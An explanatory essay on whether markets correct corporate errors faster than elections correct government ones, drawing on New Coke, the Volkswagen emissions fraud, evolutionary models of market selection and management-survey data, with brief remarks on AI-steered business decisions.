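# Whether firms face faster outside correction than governments do

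## The claim and what it compares

Many economists who compare companies and governments conclude that companies recover from their mistakes sooner. Customers can leave a company on any day, lenders can refuse it money and rivals can take its trade, whereas voters can vote a government out only once every few years. Outside correction is pressure from people who do not run an organisation (customers, rivals, lenders, investors, voters, courts) that ends an error or removes those responsible.

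In a 2015 piece for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the libertarian writer David Boaz compared how long Coca-Cola and governments took to end what he considered mistakes. He wrote it after the death of Donald Keough, a former president of Coca-Cola. The company replaced its old formula with "New Coke" on 23 April 1985 and brought the old one back on 11 July. Boaz gives the interval as "less than 11 weeks", but it was 79 days, or 11 weeks and two days. For governments, he listed 8 years and 9 months for the Iraq War, 13 years for alcohol prohibition, about 14 for the Vietnam War, 47 for federal control of airline prices and entry, and 74 for Soviet communism. He argues that a business that errs loses customers and quickly finds out, and that its owners have their own money at stake. He also says that officials who fail seldom lose their jobs and may even receive more money and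 staff.

The same reasoning turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence. An AI-steered decision is one whose options, analysis or final choice come mainly from an AI system, regardless of who signs it. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If markets correct companies quickly, an executive misled by such a system will lose money and change course, or lose the job, before the damage goes far. If correction is slow, or reaches only the errors that customers and investors can see, companies can't rely on that protection. This would somewhat weaken the argument, made by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that badly controlled AI will be unprofitable.

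### The reasons behind the claim

The economist Harold Demsetz gave a careful version of the argument in a 1982 lecture, "Competition in the Public Sector". Donald Boudreaux reprints the central passage on the blog Cafe Hayek. Demsetz argued that consumers discipline firms continuously, so poor quality or dishonesty soon makes it harder for a firm to make sales and raise capital. Voters discipline parties only at elections, he argued, and the delay lets politicians behave opportunistically in the meantime.

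People who repeat Demsetz's argument tend to leave out two of his qualifications. He wrote that a firm feels the effect of bad performance quickly "once it is discovered", so the speed he claimed is measured from the discovery, not from the error. He also thought the gap between elections was useful, because many national policies can't be judged for years. Voters who could dismiss their government every month might correct it very quickly but quite often wrongly.

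Robert Higgs, writing for the Independent Institute, complains that economists make static comparisons of markets and governments and seldom ask what happens after something goes wrong. He compares Walmart with a state motor vehicle department. A shopper with a defective product can return it or shop elsewhere, and Walmart's managers see sales and profits fall. A driver has to return to the department however bad the service is, and the department has no profit-and-loss account to show how badly it is doing. The comparison is fair for these cases, but Higgs has picked errors that any customer can judge immediately.

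The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general case. In a 2019 post, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on coercion and feedback*, he wrote that he is wary of government intervention mainly because it tends to create processes that adapt and innovate poorly. Unhappy voters can in principle elect reformers, but they have little attention to spare and must follow long chains of accountability before they secure any lasting gain. In June 2026, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson recast this as a theory about many evolving systems that influence one another, including species, nations, parties, firms and cultures. They differ in what he calls adaption power, which is how fast each can search for and adopt more adaptive alternatives. He counts capitalism as a strong adapter and governance and regulation as weak ones. He worries that governments now steer firms far more than firms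 steer governments, partly because people suppress firms' influence on governments as corruption. He thinks that if influence ran equally both ways, the strong adapters would tend to tame the weak ones and the whole would adapt better.

The value of fast adaptation depends heavily on what a system adapts to. A firm that searches quickly will find whatever raises its profit, including ways to shift costs onto others. A reader made this point under the 2026 post, naming child labour and pollution as costs that regulation exists to curb. Hanson had already conceded in 2019 that markets often adapt badly too, especially where customers mainly want to signal loyalty, conformity or wealth. He claims only that these failures have been less severe than comparable government ones, and he supports this with his reading of the track record, without figures. Governments also face some competition. Kling,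 in *Robin Hanson on libertarian thought*, shares Hanson's general view but points to the competition that the American founders tried to build into government through regular elections, federalism and separate branches.

Bryan Caplan, another economist who favours markets, thinks two of the standard explanations for why democracy does worse than markets are weak. Scholars of public choice, who apply economic reasoning to politics, often say the problem is that voters choose rarely and have to choose between whole packages of policies. Caplan replied on Econlib (2008) that buying a house and taking a job are also rare choices between packages, and that undoing either is expensive. Housing and labour markets still cope, because buyers shop around first and sellers research what buyers want. Caplan agrees that markets do better than elections, but concludes that the reason must lie elsewhere.

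His readers had suggestions:

- Home-buyers do not all choose on the same day, so a later buyer can learn from an earlier one's regret.
- A worker can quit alone, while a voter who wants a recall election has to persuade a majority.
- A house-hunter compares hundreds of packages and an American voter usually two.
- Political mistakes are hard to see, their costs arrive late, and the costs often land on people who did not make the choice.

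The last suggestion matters most here because it applies to companies too. A company's mistakes can also be hard to see, take a long time to do harm, and hurt mainly outsiders. In such cases there is much less reason to expect quick correction, however often customers get to choose.

### Why Boaz's list settles little

The 79 days measure how long Coca-Cola took to bring back its old formula, not how long it took to drop New Coke. According to *New Coke*, the company's own history of the episode, Coca-Cola brought the old formula back in July 1985 as Coca-Cola classic and sold it alongside New Coke, with separate advertising. It later renamed the newer drink Coke II and discontinued it only in 2002. The company had launched New Coke in response to 15 consecutive years of a shrinking lead over its chief competitor. If the count starts with that decline, Coca-Cola looks about as slow as the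 politicians who kept prohibition.

Coca-Cola still reversed course within a season, even though it had tested the new formula on nearly 200,000 people and staked its main brand on the result. But the conditions for correction were about as favorable as they could be. Customers noticed the change at the first sip, knew who had made it and agreed on the remedy, and the company still had the recipe. These conditions are absent in a war. Voters can disagree for years about whether it is failing, withdrawal does harm of its own, and nobody can restore the situation that existed before the war.

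Boaz's choice of cases also favors companies. He compares a corporate error famous for being short-lived with political errors famous for lasting a long time. He leaves out quick political reversals, such as the British government's decision to abandon most of its 2022 mini-budget within weeks. Soviet communism is a strange example in a comparison with voting, since Soviet citizens had no competitive elections. Corporate errors that nobody has discovered yet can't be counted either, so companies as a group appear to be corrected faster than they are.

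Volkswagen, by contrast, admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department that for about nine and a half years, from about May 2006 to about November 2015, its employees had agreed to deceive American regulators and customers about diesel emissions. Supervisors had realised that the company could not design a diesel engine that would meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test and cut back the emission controls on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

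Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software in the autumn of 2006. That November a supervisor in charge of engine development heard their objections, decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected the software was the cause and used a document to explain it to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document. In March 2014 Volkswagen staff learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three vehicles on the road and found two of them far over the emissions limit. For well over a year, regulators asked the company increasingly specific questions and got false answers. An employee told them the truth on 19 August 2015, against instructions. Volkswagen admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public on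 18 September. About 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States had the software.

About 8 years and 10 months passed between the decision in November 2006 and the admission in September 2015, which is slightly longer than Boaz's figure for the Iraq War.

One fraud, picked because it lasted, is no better a guide to companies in general than New Coke is, and a concealed fraud differs from an honest misjudgement. The case does illustrate Demsetz's condition well, though. Competition did not expose the software. If anything, it supplied the motive for the fraud, because the company expected a compliant engine to sell poorly. Much of the damage was external harm, which falls on people outside the firm and does not appear in its accounts, so neither buyers nor shareholders had an obvious reason to investigate. People at a university and at public agencies ended the fraud, so a list like Boaz's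 would have to credit part of this corporate correction to government.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for these pressures come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, an investor sells or an employee quits. Voice means pressing the organisation to change, for example by complaining, protesting or voting. People who say that firms face faster correction mostly have exit in mind.

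Hirschman came to the idea through a case in which exit did not work. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that he wanted to know why the Nigerian railways performed so poorly despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the commercial shippers, who had the most reason to complain and the most influence, had quickly moved their cargo to the trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers did not much care about the lost business, and the customers most likely to press them to improve had gone. Exit corrects an organisation only if losing customers harms it. Private firms with large reserves or very patient investors can also withstand such losses for a while without improving.

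By contrast, the reversal on New Coke owed a lot to voice. Boaz attributes quick correction to lost customers, but Coca-Cola mostly describes complaints. Calls to its consumer hotline rose from 400 a day before the change to 1,500 a day by June. People formed protest groups, one of which claimed 100,000 recruits, and stockpiled the old drink. The angriest customers were loyal ones who wanted their product back, so they had a reason to complain before they left.

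Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested how voice works on companies using data on tweets to major American airlines. They modelled voice as an informal understanding between a firm and its customers, and predicted more of it in concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the trade. Passengers did tweet more when punctuality got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights, and airlines were more likely to reply to customers in those markets. So voice can put pressure on a dominant firm even when exit puts little on it. However, an airline can reply without improving its punctuality, and lateness is easy for passengers to detect. Customers can't complain about faults they can't detect, such as Volkswagen's nitrogen oxide emissions in 2010.

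### Three objects and four steps

People use "correction" for at least three different events, and a lot of confusion comes from setting one beside another.

| What changes | In a firm | In a government |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | Managers withdraw a product or cancel a project | Ministers, legislators or courts reverse a policy |
| The people in charge | A board dismisses the chief executive, or a buyer takes over and installs new managers | Voters or the governing party remove the leaders |
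| The organisation itself | Creditors or owners close it, break it up or sell it | Very rare: a state collapses or splits |

An election belongs in the middle row, alongside the dismissal of a chief executive. New Coke belongs in the row above because the decision changed while the people stayed. Roberto Goizueta, the chief executive who launched the drink, was telling employees ten years later that it had been an example of "taking intelligent risks". How long it took to correct the Iraq War also depends on the row. American voters gave the White House to the other party in November 2008, three years before the end date Boaz uses. Bankruptcy belongs in the bottom row, and democratic governments have almost no equivalent.

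Replacing the people who made a decision does not guarantee that the decision will change, either. The Volkswagen supervisor who approved the software in November 2006 left that post in April 2007, but his successors kept the software for another eight years.

Each of these corrections also requires four steps. Someone outside must notice that something is wrong, someone must trace the cause, someone must impose a penalty, and someone must put a better decision, manager or organisation in place. At Volkswagen, noticing the problem took more than seven years, from November 2006 to March 2014. Tracing the cause took another 18 months. The penalty came 16 months later, in January 2017, when Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. A judge later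 accepted the plea, and the Justice Department announced convictions on three felony charges. As for replacement, Volkswagen had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more by the time of the plea, and prosecutors still called its reforms incomplete.

Most of the delay in correcting Volkswagen came at the first step, before customers, lenders or shareholders had anything to react to. Coca-Cola's customers noticed and traced the change within days because the company had announced it. A mechanism that speeds up penalties, such as a stock market that reacts quickly, would have done little to shorten Volkswagen's first seven years.

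### The annual removal rate

A general comparison of speed requires a rate, which famous cases cannot provide. The annual removal rate, *h*, is the chance that a firm, manager or government in place at the start of a year is gone by the end of that year. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of remaining after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the chance of removal in year *k* is *h*(1 − *h*)^(*k* − 1). Multiplying each *k* by its chance and adding the results gives an average wait of 1/*h* years.

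Suppose, with invented numbers, that chief executives face an *h* of 0.10. The average wait is 1/0.10, or ten years. About 59% (0.9⁵) are still in post after five years and about 35% after ten. Suppose also that governments face an election every four years, lose 40% of them, and can leave office no other way. They last 1/0.40, or 2.5, elections on average, which is also ten years. But a tenth of the executives go in the first year and more than a quarter within three, while every government stays for at least four years. Someone worried about a leader who does great damage early would much prefer the executives' pattern, even though the averages are the same.

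A constant *h* is a simplification that already does not hold for the elections in this example. More seriously, *h* counts every departure, deserved or not. If badly run firms disappear at 12% a year and well-run firms at 10%, they last about 8.3 and 10 years on average. Bad management then shortens a firm's expected life by less than two years, so there is very little correction despite the high turnover. Comparing firms with governments on accuracy as well as speed would require separate rates for the badly run and the rest within each group.

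## The theory that competition weeds out badly run firms

Market selection is the process by which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close. It is supposed to remove badly run firms faster than others. If it works, it gives firms a large advantage over governments, because a firm that makes an error earns less than its rivals and loses market share to them, even if nobody notices the error or traces its cause.

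### Alchian's argument

The American economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from a problem with the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty, a manager can't do this, because each action could have many results, and the possible results of different actions overlap. Suppose one product offers a higher profit on average but might lose a great deal of money, while another offers a smaller, steadier profit. Nobody can know beforehand which will earn more. The manager can prefer one spread of results to the other, but the goal of maximising profit doesn't settle the choice.

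Alchian therefore looked at what happens to firms rather than what their managers intend. Firms try many different things, for good reasons, bad reasons or none. Those whose choices turn out to bring in more money than they cost stay in business, and those that lose money disappear, however clever or foolish their reasoning. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one, so it only has to do better than its actual rivals, which may be quite bad.

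He illustrated this with an example in which thousands of motorists leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the motorists on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to a different road, stranded motorists there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing the drivers' plans.

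The same can happen in an industry when wages rise. Every employer may truthfully say in a survey that he has not changed how many people he employs. But firms that happened to use less labour for each machine now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour even though no manager decided to use less.

Alchian then allowed for some deliberate behaviour. Managers who can't calculate the best action copy firms that seem to be doing well. He thought many business customs, such as standard mark-ups and advertising budgets, began this way. Copying also protects managers, since one who breaks with custom and fails looks reckless. Copies are imperfect, though, and a flawed copy sometimes works better than the original, so new practices appear even among people who are only trying to imitate.

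Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. In *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, the historian Clément Levallois (2008) recounts that Alchian added this analogy after readers of an early draft suggested it, and that when the economist Edith Penrose criticised it, he answered that the theory stood without it. Levallois sees the core of the argument as the statistical idea that an industry can change in an orderly way while each firm in it behaves erratically.

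Alchian had much less faith in trial and error inside a single firm. For it to lead to the best practice, the manager must be able to tell a success from a failure, and each step must improve on the last. He compared the manager to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to climb down again to reach the top of the heap. When conditions keep changing, the manager also can't compare this year's result with what a different choice would have brought. Most of the learning then takes place in the industry rather than in the firm. This is a harsh form of correction, because a badly run firm fails unless its managers copy a better rival in time.

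### What survival proves

A firm can last a long time through luck, so its age alone doesn't show that it is well run. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. The chance that a game is still running falls only with the square root of its length, so games that last a hundred times as long are only ten times as rare. To judge whether a century in business is evidence of good management, one therefore needs to know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

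Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, draw a more confident lesson from the same article. They treat a firm's survival as some evidence that it is relatively efficient, and as a reason for regulators to hesitate before interfering with it. They argue that even bureaucracy and duplicated decisions might be useful, because they could keep individual employees' biases in check. Inferring efficiency from survival seems reasonable for a practice that is common among surviving firms and rare among failed ones, but survival is weak evidence about any single firm, which may have survived by luck, like Borel's coin-tossers.

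A firm's survival is also evidence only about its profit. Competition can correct an error that nobody has noticed only if the error lowers the firm's own profit. If an error raises profit by harming outsiders, the firms that make it gain an advantage over those that don't. Volkswagen's diesel software, which cheated on emissions tests, met Alchian's standard of profitability for about nine years.

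### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman, another American economist, went much further in 1953. In a passage that Manne and Zywicki reprint, he argued that firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and knew everything they needed to succeed. He did not think that businessmen solve the equations in economics textbooks, any more than billiard players calculate angles. He reasoned that a firm's decisions might come from habit, chance or anything else, but if they happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximiser, the firm will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Otherwise, it will lose resources and can survive only if someone outside supplies more. Critics objected that businessmen do not and cannot behave this way. Friedman (1953) replied that this was largely irrelevant unless a different assumption gave better predictions.

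Alchian had claimed only that survivors beat their actual rivals. If ten firms all manage their stock badly, the least bad of them can do very well, and Alchian's argument doesn't imply that it will manage its stock any better. Friedman's version requires that some firm has tried the best practice, or something near it, and that competition is tough enough to drive out all the others. Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, argued in 1951 that this would happen in the long run wherever firms compete actively and do not each hold a separate monopoly.

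People who count on competition to correct business errors often rely on Friedman's version of the theory without saying so. In Alchian's version, firms that do worse than their rivals tend to fail, but the survivors may still make many serious mistakes, and competition gives no protection against a mistake they all share.

### Winter's objections and the model of routines

The economist Sidney Winter found a gap in Friedman's reasoning in the 1960s. Selection improves an industry only if successful firms keep doing what made them successful. A firm that makes the right decision by chance this year can use its profits to grow, but nothing ensures that it will decide equally well next year, when it is larger.

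Winter and Richard Nelson therefore built their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, around routines. These are lasting rules that a firm follows on matters such as pricing, production and investment, instead of working out the best choice each time. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) describes Nelson and Winter's firms as having their rules from the start and not maximising anything. Nelson and Winter modelled firms this way because finding the most profitable choice can take a lot of skill and computation.

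*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a survey of the field, summarises the version of the model that comes closest to supporting Friedman. In this version, firms pay for their growth out of retained earnings, the profits owners leave in the business. A firm whose routine earns 8% on its capital can then grow by up to 8% a year, and one that earns 5% by up to 5%. The firms that use the most profitable routine grow fastest and eventually hold almost the whole market, so the industry ends up looking as Friedman said it would.

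The result depends on three assumptions:

- Prices are fixed. A successful type of firm can expand without driving down the price of what it sells.
- All firms have access to the same technology, so a difference in profit reflects how a firm is run and not, for example, a patent.
- Routines last, so a well-run firm is still well run when it is ten times the size.

Nelson and Winter knew that the assumption about prices might not hold. They warned that the ranking of routines by profit may change with market conditions, in which case no routine is the most profitable under all conditions. Tjalling Koopmans had raised a related objection in 1957, arguing that economists whose belief in profit maximisation rests on a selection process should model that process rather than assume its result.

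The assumption that routines last weakens the case that selection corrects errors quickly, because a firm with a bad routine shrinks without fixing it. Real managers sometimes do change their methods, and an industry can then improve much faster than the model implies, but selection is only partly responsible for that improvement.

### How long selection takes

The speed of selection depends on the gap between growth rates. Suppose the sales of well-run firms grow faster than those of badly run firms by *d* a year, with continuous compounding. Let *R* be the badly run firms' market share divided by the well-run firms' share. After *t* years,

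*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(−*dt*),

so the logarithm of *R* falls by *d* every year. If each group starts with half the market, *R* is 1. When the badly run firms are down to a tenth of the market, *R* is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.20. Dividing this by 0.03 gives about 73 years for a gap of 3 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.10 gives 22 years for a gap of 10 points. The table gives the wait for other shares.

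| Gap in growth rates | Years to fall from 50% to 40% | To 25% | To 10% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41 | 110 | 220 | 460 |
| 3 points | 14 | 37 | 73 | 153 |
| 10 points | 4 | 11 | 22 | 46 |

Which row is realistic depends on the differences researchers measure between real firms. But even the bottom row shows slow change by political standards. With a gap of 10 points, the badly run firms' market share falls from 50% to about 40% in the four years between two elections. Their share also takes slightly longer to fall from 10% to 1% than from 50% to 10%.

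Differences in closure rates work the same way. If 12% of badly run firms and 10% of well-run firms close each year, no new firms replace them, and the surviving firms all grow at the same rate, then *d* is about 2.2 points. Badly run firms would then take about 98 years to fall from half of the market to a tenth.

A second piece of arithmetic shows what selection feeds on. Let firm *i* have market share *s*ᵢ and a fixed growth rate *g*ᵢ, and let *G* be the average growth rate, weighted by market share. A firm's share changes by *s*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *G*) a year, since it gains ground only if it grows faster than average. Multiplying each change by the firm's growth rate and adding up gives the yearly change in *G*:

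Σ *s*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *G*)*g*ᵢ = Σ *s*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *G*)².

The right-hand side is the variance of growth rates across firms. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whose methods Alchian had learned as a student, published a closely related result for living populations in 1930.

Suppose firms with half the market grow at 2% a year and the rest grow at 5%. The average is 3.5%, and each group is 1.5 points away from it. The variance is 0.015², or 0.000225, so selection raises the average by only about 0.02 percentage points in the first year. If the gap between the two growth rates were 10 points instead of 3, selection would raise the average by 0.25 points, about 11 times as much, because the effect depends on the square of the gap. The effect also shrinks as the slower firms lose market share. Once they are down to a tenth of the market, the variance is 36% of what it was at the start.

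If every firm grows at the same rate, the variance is zero and selection produces no improvement, even if all the firms are badly run. Rivals who follow the same AI advice could end up in this position. A new firm with a different method would restore some variety, but someone would have to start and fund it. The formula also describes improvement in growth, which is not the same as improvement in management.

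### Why cautious firms can outlast profitable ones

The theory has problems even when firms differ a lot. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner tested Friedman's claim in a model where earnings are uncertain and firms can go bankrupt. They define profit as what owners can expect to take out of the firm over the years, with later payments discounted at the interest rate, because earnings that never leave the firm are no use to an investor. The firm has a capital reserve that rises with earnings and falls with losses and dividends. When the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails.

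An owner who wants the most from dividends must decide how large a reserve to keep. An extra dollar in the reserve helps the firm survive a run of losses, but it adds less protection as the reserve grows. At some level, *b*, an extra dollar is worth no more to the owner in the reserve than as a dividend. The best policy is to pay no dividends while the reserve is below *b* and to pay out any excess above it. The reserve therefore never exceeds *b*, so a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out. This may be very unlikely in any one year, but the firm faces the risk indefinitely, so it is certain to fail eventually. Dutta and Radner prove that the average time to failure is finite.

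A more cautious firm may escape. Suppose it earns *m* a year on average, pays a fixed dividend of *w* a year that is lower than *m*, and starts with a reserve of *y*. If *v* is the variance of its yearly earnings, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*v*).

A hypothetical firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the interest rate is 5%. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, an owner who maximises dividends caps the reserve at about $36 million. If the firm instead starts with $36 million and pays out a fixed $8 million a year, it has about a 76% chance of lasting forever.

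Profit maximisers are certain to fail eventually, but the failure may be a very long way off. Starting from a full reserve, the dividend-maximising firm in this example lasts about 620 years on average. If the standard deviation is $30 million, the average drops to about 48 years, even though the owner keeps a much larger reserve of about $120 million. So the result could matter a lot in volatile industries but hardly at all in steady ones.

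Dutta and Radner argue that a firm can attract investors without maximising their returns, because investors only need the going market return. A firm with an unusually good technology can pay that much and still hoard some of its earnings. Investors would fund only maximisers if anyone could copy the best technology instantly and without limit, but copying takes time. As new firms keep arriving, those that can last forever accumulate while the maximisers keep failing, so the maximisers' share of all firms tends towards zero.

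This result breaks Friedman's link between surviving and maximising profit. Alchian's simpler point still holds, since a firm that pays its owners at least as much as it earns on average is still certain to fail. But removal rates become harder to interpret as correction, because a firm may fail after serving its owners as well as anyone could, while another may survive simply because it has a large cash reserve. That reserve would also protect a later manager who makes bad decisions. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model, but they note that the threat of one might limit such hoarding, though perhaps not end it.

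### How efficient firms can lose

Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, removed the randomness and let prices change. In their basic model, each firm has one owner, who spends part of the revenue and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. No owner can borrow money or invest in another firm.

Friedman's claim about individual firms holds up fairly well here. If two owners are equally patient and only one maximises profit, the other firm's share of capital shrinks towards zero, provided the profit maximiser's return is never lower and is repeatedly higher by a clear margin. Patience matters because patient owners reinvest more, so a patient owner of a mediocre firm can outlast an impatient owner of an excellent one.

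Price swings can keep an economy from ever settling on the right mix of goods, even when every firm maximises profit. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods that people want to use together, like left and right shoes. One firm makes almost nothing but the first good, and the other makes almost nothing but the second. When the first firm has too much capital, it produces so much that the price of its good collapses, and it loses money and shrinks. The second firm makes large profits and grows too big, and a period later it loses money and shrinks in turn. If people are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, these swings never die out. In some versions, the first firm's share of the capital moves chaotically between about a fifth and nearly all of it.

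Their next example is worse. There are now four firms, and this is what each can make from one unit of input:

| Firm | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. Giving about 26% of a unit of input to firm 1 and the rest to firm 2 yields as much of the first good as firm 4 makes from a unit, and about 0.76 of the second good, compared with firm 4's 0.7. A different split beats firm 3. But when people want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, Blume and Easley's simulations end with firms 3 and 4 holding all the capital. These firms probably last because they are less specialised and so lose less when one price collapses. When Blume and Easley added firm 1 to an economy that had only firms 3 and 4, it lost everything, even when it started with a third of all the capital.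 If firms 1 and 2 had merged, so that one owner could divide the capital sensibly between them, they would have driven out the other two.

Investors could use a stock market or a bank to move money to the right firm before prices changed. Blume and Easley find that this works if all investors foresee returns correctly. They never fund a firm that fails to maximise profit, so selection has no such firms to remove. If investors disagree, a bad firm's survival depends on whether the people who believe in it keep their wealth. Blume and Easley's later survey describes how those people can gain wealth. Optimists may push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed investors prefer to spend their money now rather than save it, which gradually shifts wealth to the optimists. This can't happen if people can trade on every possible outcome and are equally patient, but real markets do not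 offer trades on every outcome.

Saint-Paul's *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* finds a similar tension in a model where successful firms multiply faster than unsuccessful ones. Stronger selection brings the mix of firms closer to the best mix at any one time, but it tends to make the economy less stable.

The results still show that if two firms have the same technology and equally patient owners, and one repeatedly does worse than the other, the worse one disappears. Much of what people mean by a badly run firm fits this description. The results give less support to the belief that competition will find the right balance between industries, or that an efficient newcomer will displace established firms.

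### Surviving by hurting rivals

In all of these models each firm looks after its own results and takes market prices as given. Mark Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considered a firm large enough to affect its rivals. Such a firm can do something that lowers its own profit, and so its own chance of surviving, but lowers its rivals' profits by more. He calls this spiteful, although the managers need not intend harm.

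Suppose, for example, that two firms sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make, and each also has fixed costs of $700. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If both maximise profit, each makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900 before fixed costs, or $200 after them. If one firm makes 40 units instead and its rival still makes 30, the price drops to $30. The first firm then earns $800 before fixed costs and $100 after them, while its rival earns $600 before fixed costs and loses $100 after them. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 25 units, but it would still lose $75.

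The firm that departed from maximising survives Alchian's test of positive profit, and the one that maximised does not. Customers benefit from the lower price at first but face a monopoly once the rival has gone. A manager could also come across such a policy by accident, for instance by chasing market share for its own sake, and then take the rival's failure as proof of good judgement.

Schaffer's objection depends on market power. In an industry with hundreds of small firms, one firm's extra output barely moves the price, so that firm bears almost the whole loss from overproducing. Selection then works against it much as Alchian described.

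## How quickly competition and bankruptcy remove badly run firms

Badly run firms disappear quickly only if they grow much more slowly than their rivals or fail much more often. To measure either difference, economists have to identify badly run firms without looking at their profits, because otherwise badly run firms would make less money by definition.

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) used telephone interviews to measure how well firms were managed. In the summer of 2004, their interviewers spoke to plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Germany, France and Britain. Each manufacturer was rated from 1 to 5 on 18 practices for monitoring work, setting targets and handling staff that a consulting firm considered important, and its management score is the average of those ratings. For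 example, a firm gets a low rating for promotion if it promotes people purely for long service, and a high rating for monitoring if it tracks its output continuously and shares the figures with staff.

Managers tend to give whatever answer they think an interviewer wants, so the interviewers asked for recent examples from the plant and didn't mention that they were scoring the answers. They also didn't know how the firm was doing financially, so they couldn't score it higher for being profitable. As a check, Bloom and Van Reenen had different interviewers question different managers at 64 of the firms. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) reports a correlation of only 0.51 from the same check on 222 firms. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real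 differences between plants in the same firm, but a single firm's score is still a rough measure.

The score also leaves out strategy, including pricing and acquisitions, so a company could score 5 and still make a strategic mistake like launching New Coke. The surveys therefore show how long firms survive with poor day-to-day management. A bad strategic decision might come to light more quickly or more slowly.

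### The long tail

About 7% of the firms scored two or less, which means their managers barely monitor people or processes, set ineffective targets, and treat good and bad workers much the same. Average scores ranged from 3.04 for British firms to 3.32 for American firms. But differences between countries accounted for only 2% of the variation in scores, while 56% was between firms in the same country and industry, which are the firms most likely to be competing with one another.

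Productivity varies widely within industries too. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) cites calculations by the economist Chad Syverson for narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces four times as much per worker as one at the 10th. Part of that gap comes from better machinery, but when plants are compared by total factor productivity, the better plant still produces almost twice as much from the same labour, capital and other inputs. These gaps persist over time and are usually wider in other countries than in the United States.

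Management explains some of the productivity gap between firms. In their 2007 study, Bloom and Van Reenen found that moving from the bottom quarter of management scores to the top quarter was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity, depending on what else they controlled for. They did not claim that better management caused the higher productivity, since a productive firm may have more money to spend on improving its management. The 2016 study, which used data on more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries, attributes about 30% of the productivity gap between strong and weak firms to management.

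### How much sooner badly run firms fail

Bloom and Van Reenen found that sales grew faster at well-run firms, but productivity grew no faster there than at other firms. They note that selection would produce this pattern if firms never changed how they were run, as in Nelson and Winter's model.

Competition and bankruptcy appear to remove badly run firms very gradually. Bloom and Van Reenen's estimates imply that sales at a firm three-quarters of the way up the ranking by management score grow about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than at a firm a quarter of the way up, and that the better-run firm's chance of going bankrupt in any year is about 0.2 percentage points lower.

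In the year after the interviews, eight of the 709 firms with usable data went bankrupt, a rate of 1.13%. If the two firms' risks lie equally far above and below that average and stay the same every year, the worse-run firm has about a 1.23% chance of going bankrupt each year and the better-run one about 1.03%. The average wait before bankruptcy would then be about 82 years for the worse-run firm and 97 years for the better-run one. After ten years, 88% of the worse-run firms would have avoided bankruptcy, compared with 90% of the better-run ones.

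The gaps in sales growth and bankruptcy rates between better-run and worse-run firms add up to about 2 percentage points a year. At that rate, worse-run firms would take more than a century to fall from half of the market to a tenth, according to the market-share formula for selection.

This calculation assumes that no firm improves, and it leaves out takeovers and voluntary closures. It is also based on eight bankruptcies in one fairly calm year. The data are consistent with an effect on bankruptcy anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. The much larger 2016 study also found that well-managed firms were significantly more likely to survive, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. But even if the bankruptcy gap were twice as large, the wait would still be close to a century, because most of the 2-point gap comes from sales growth.

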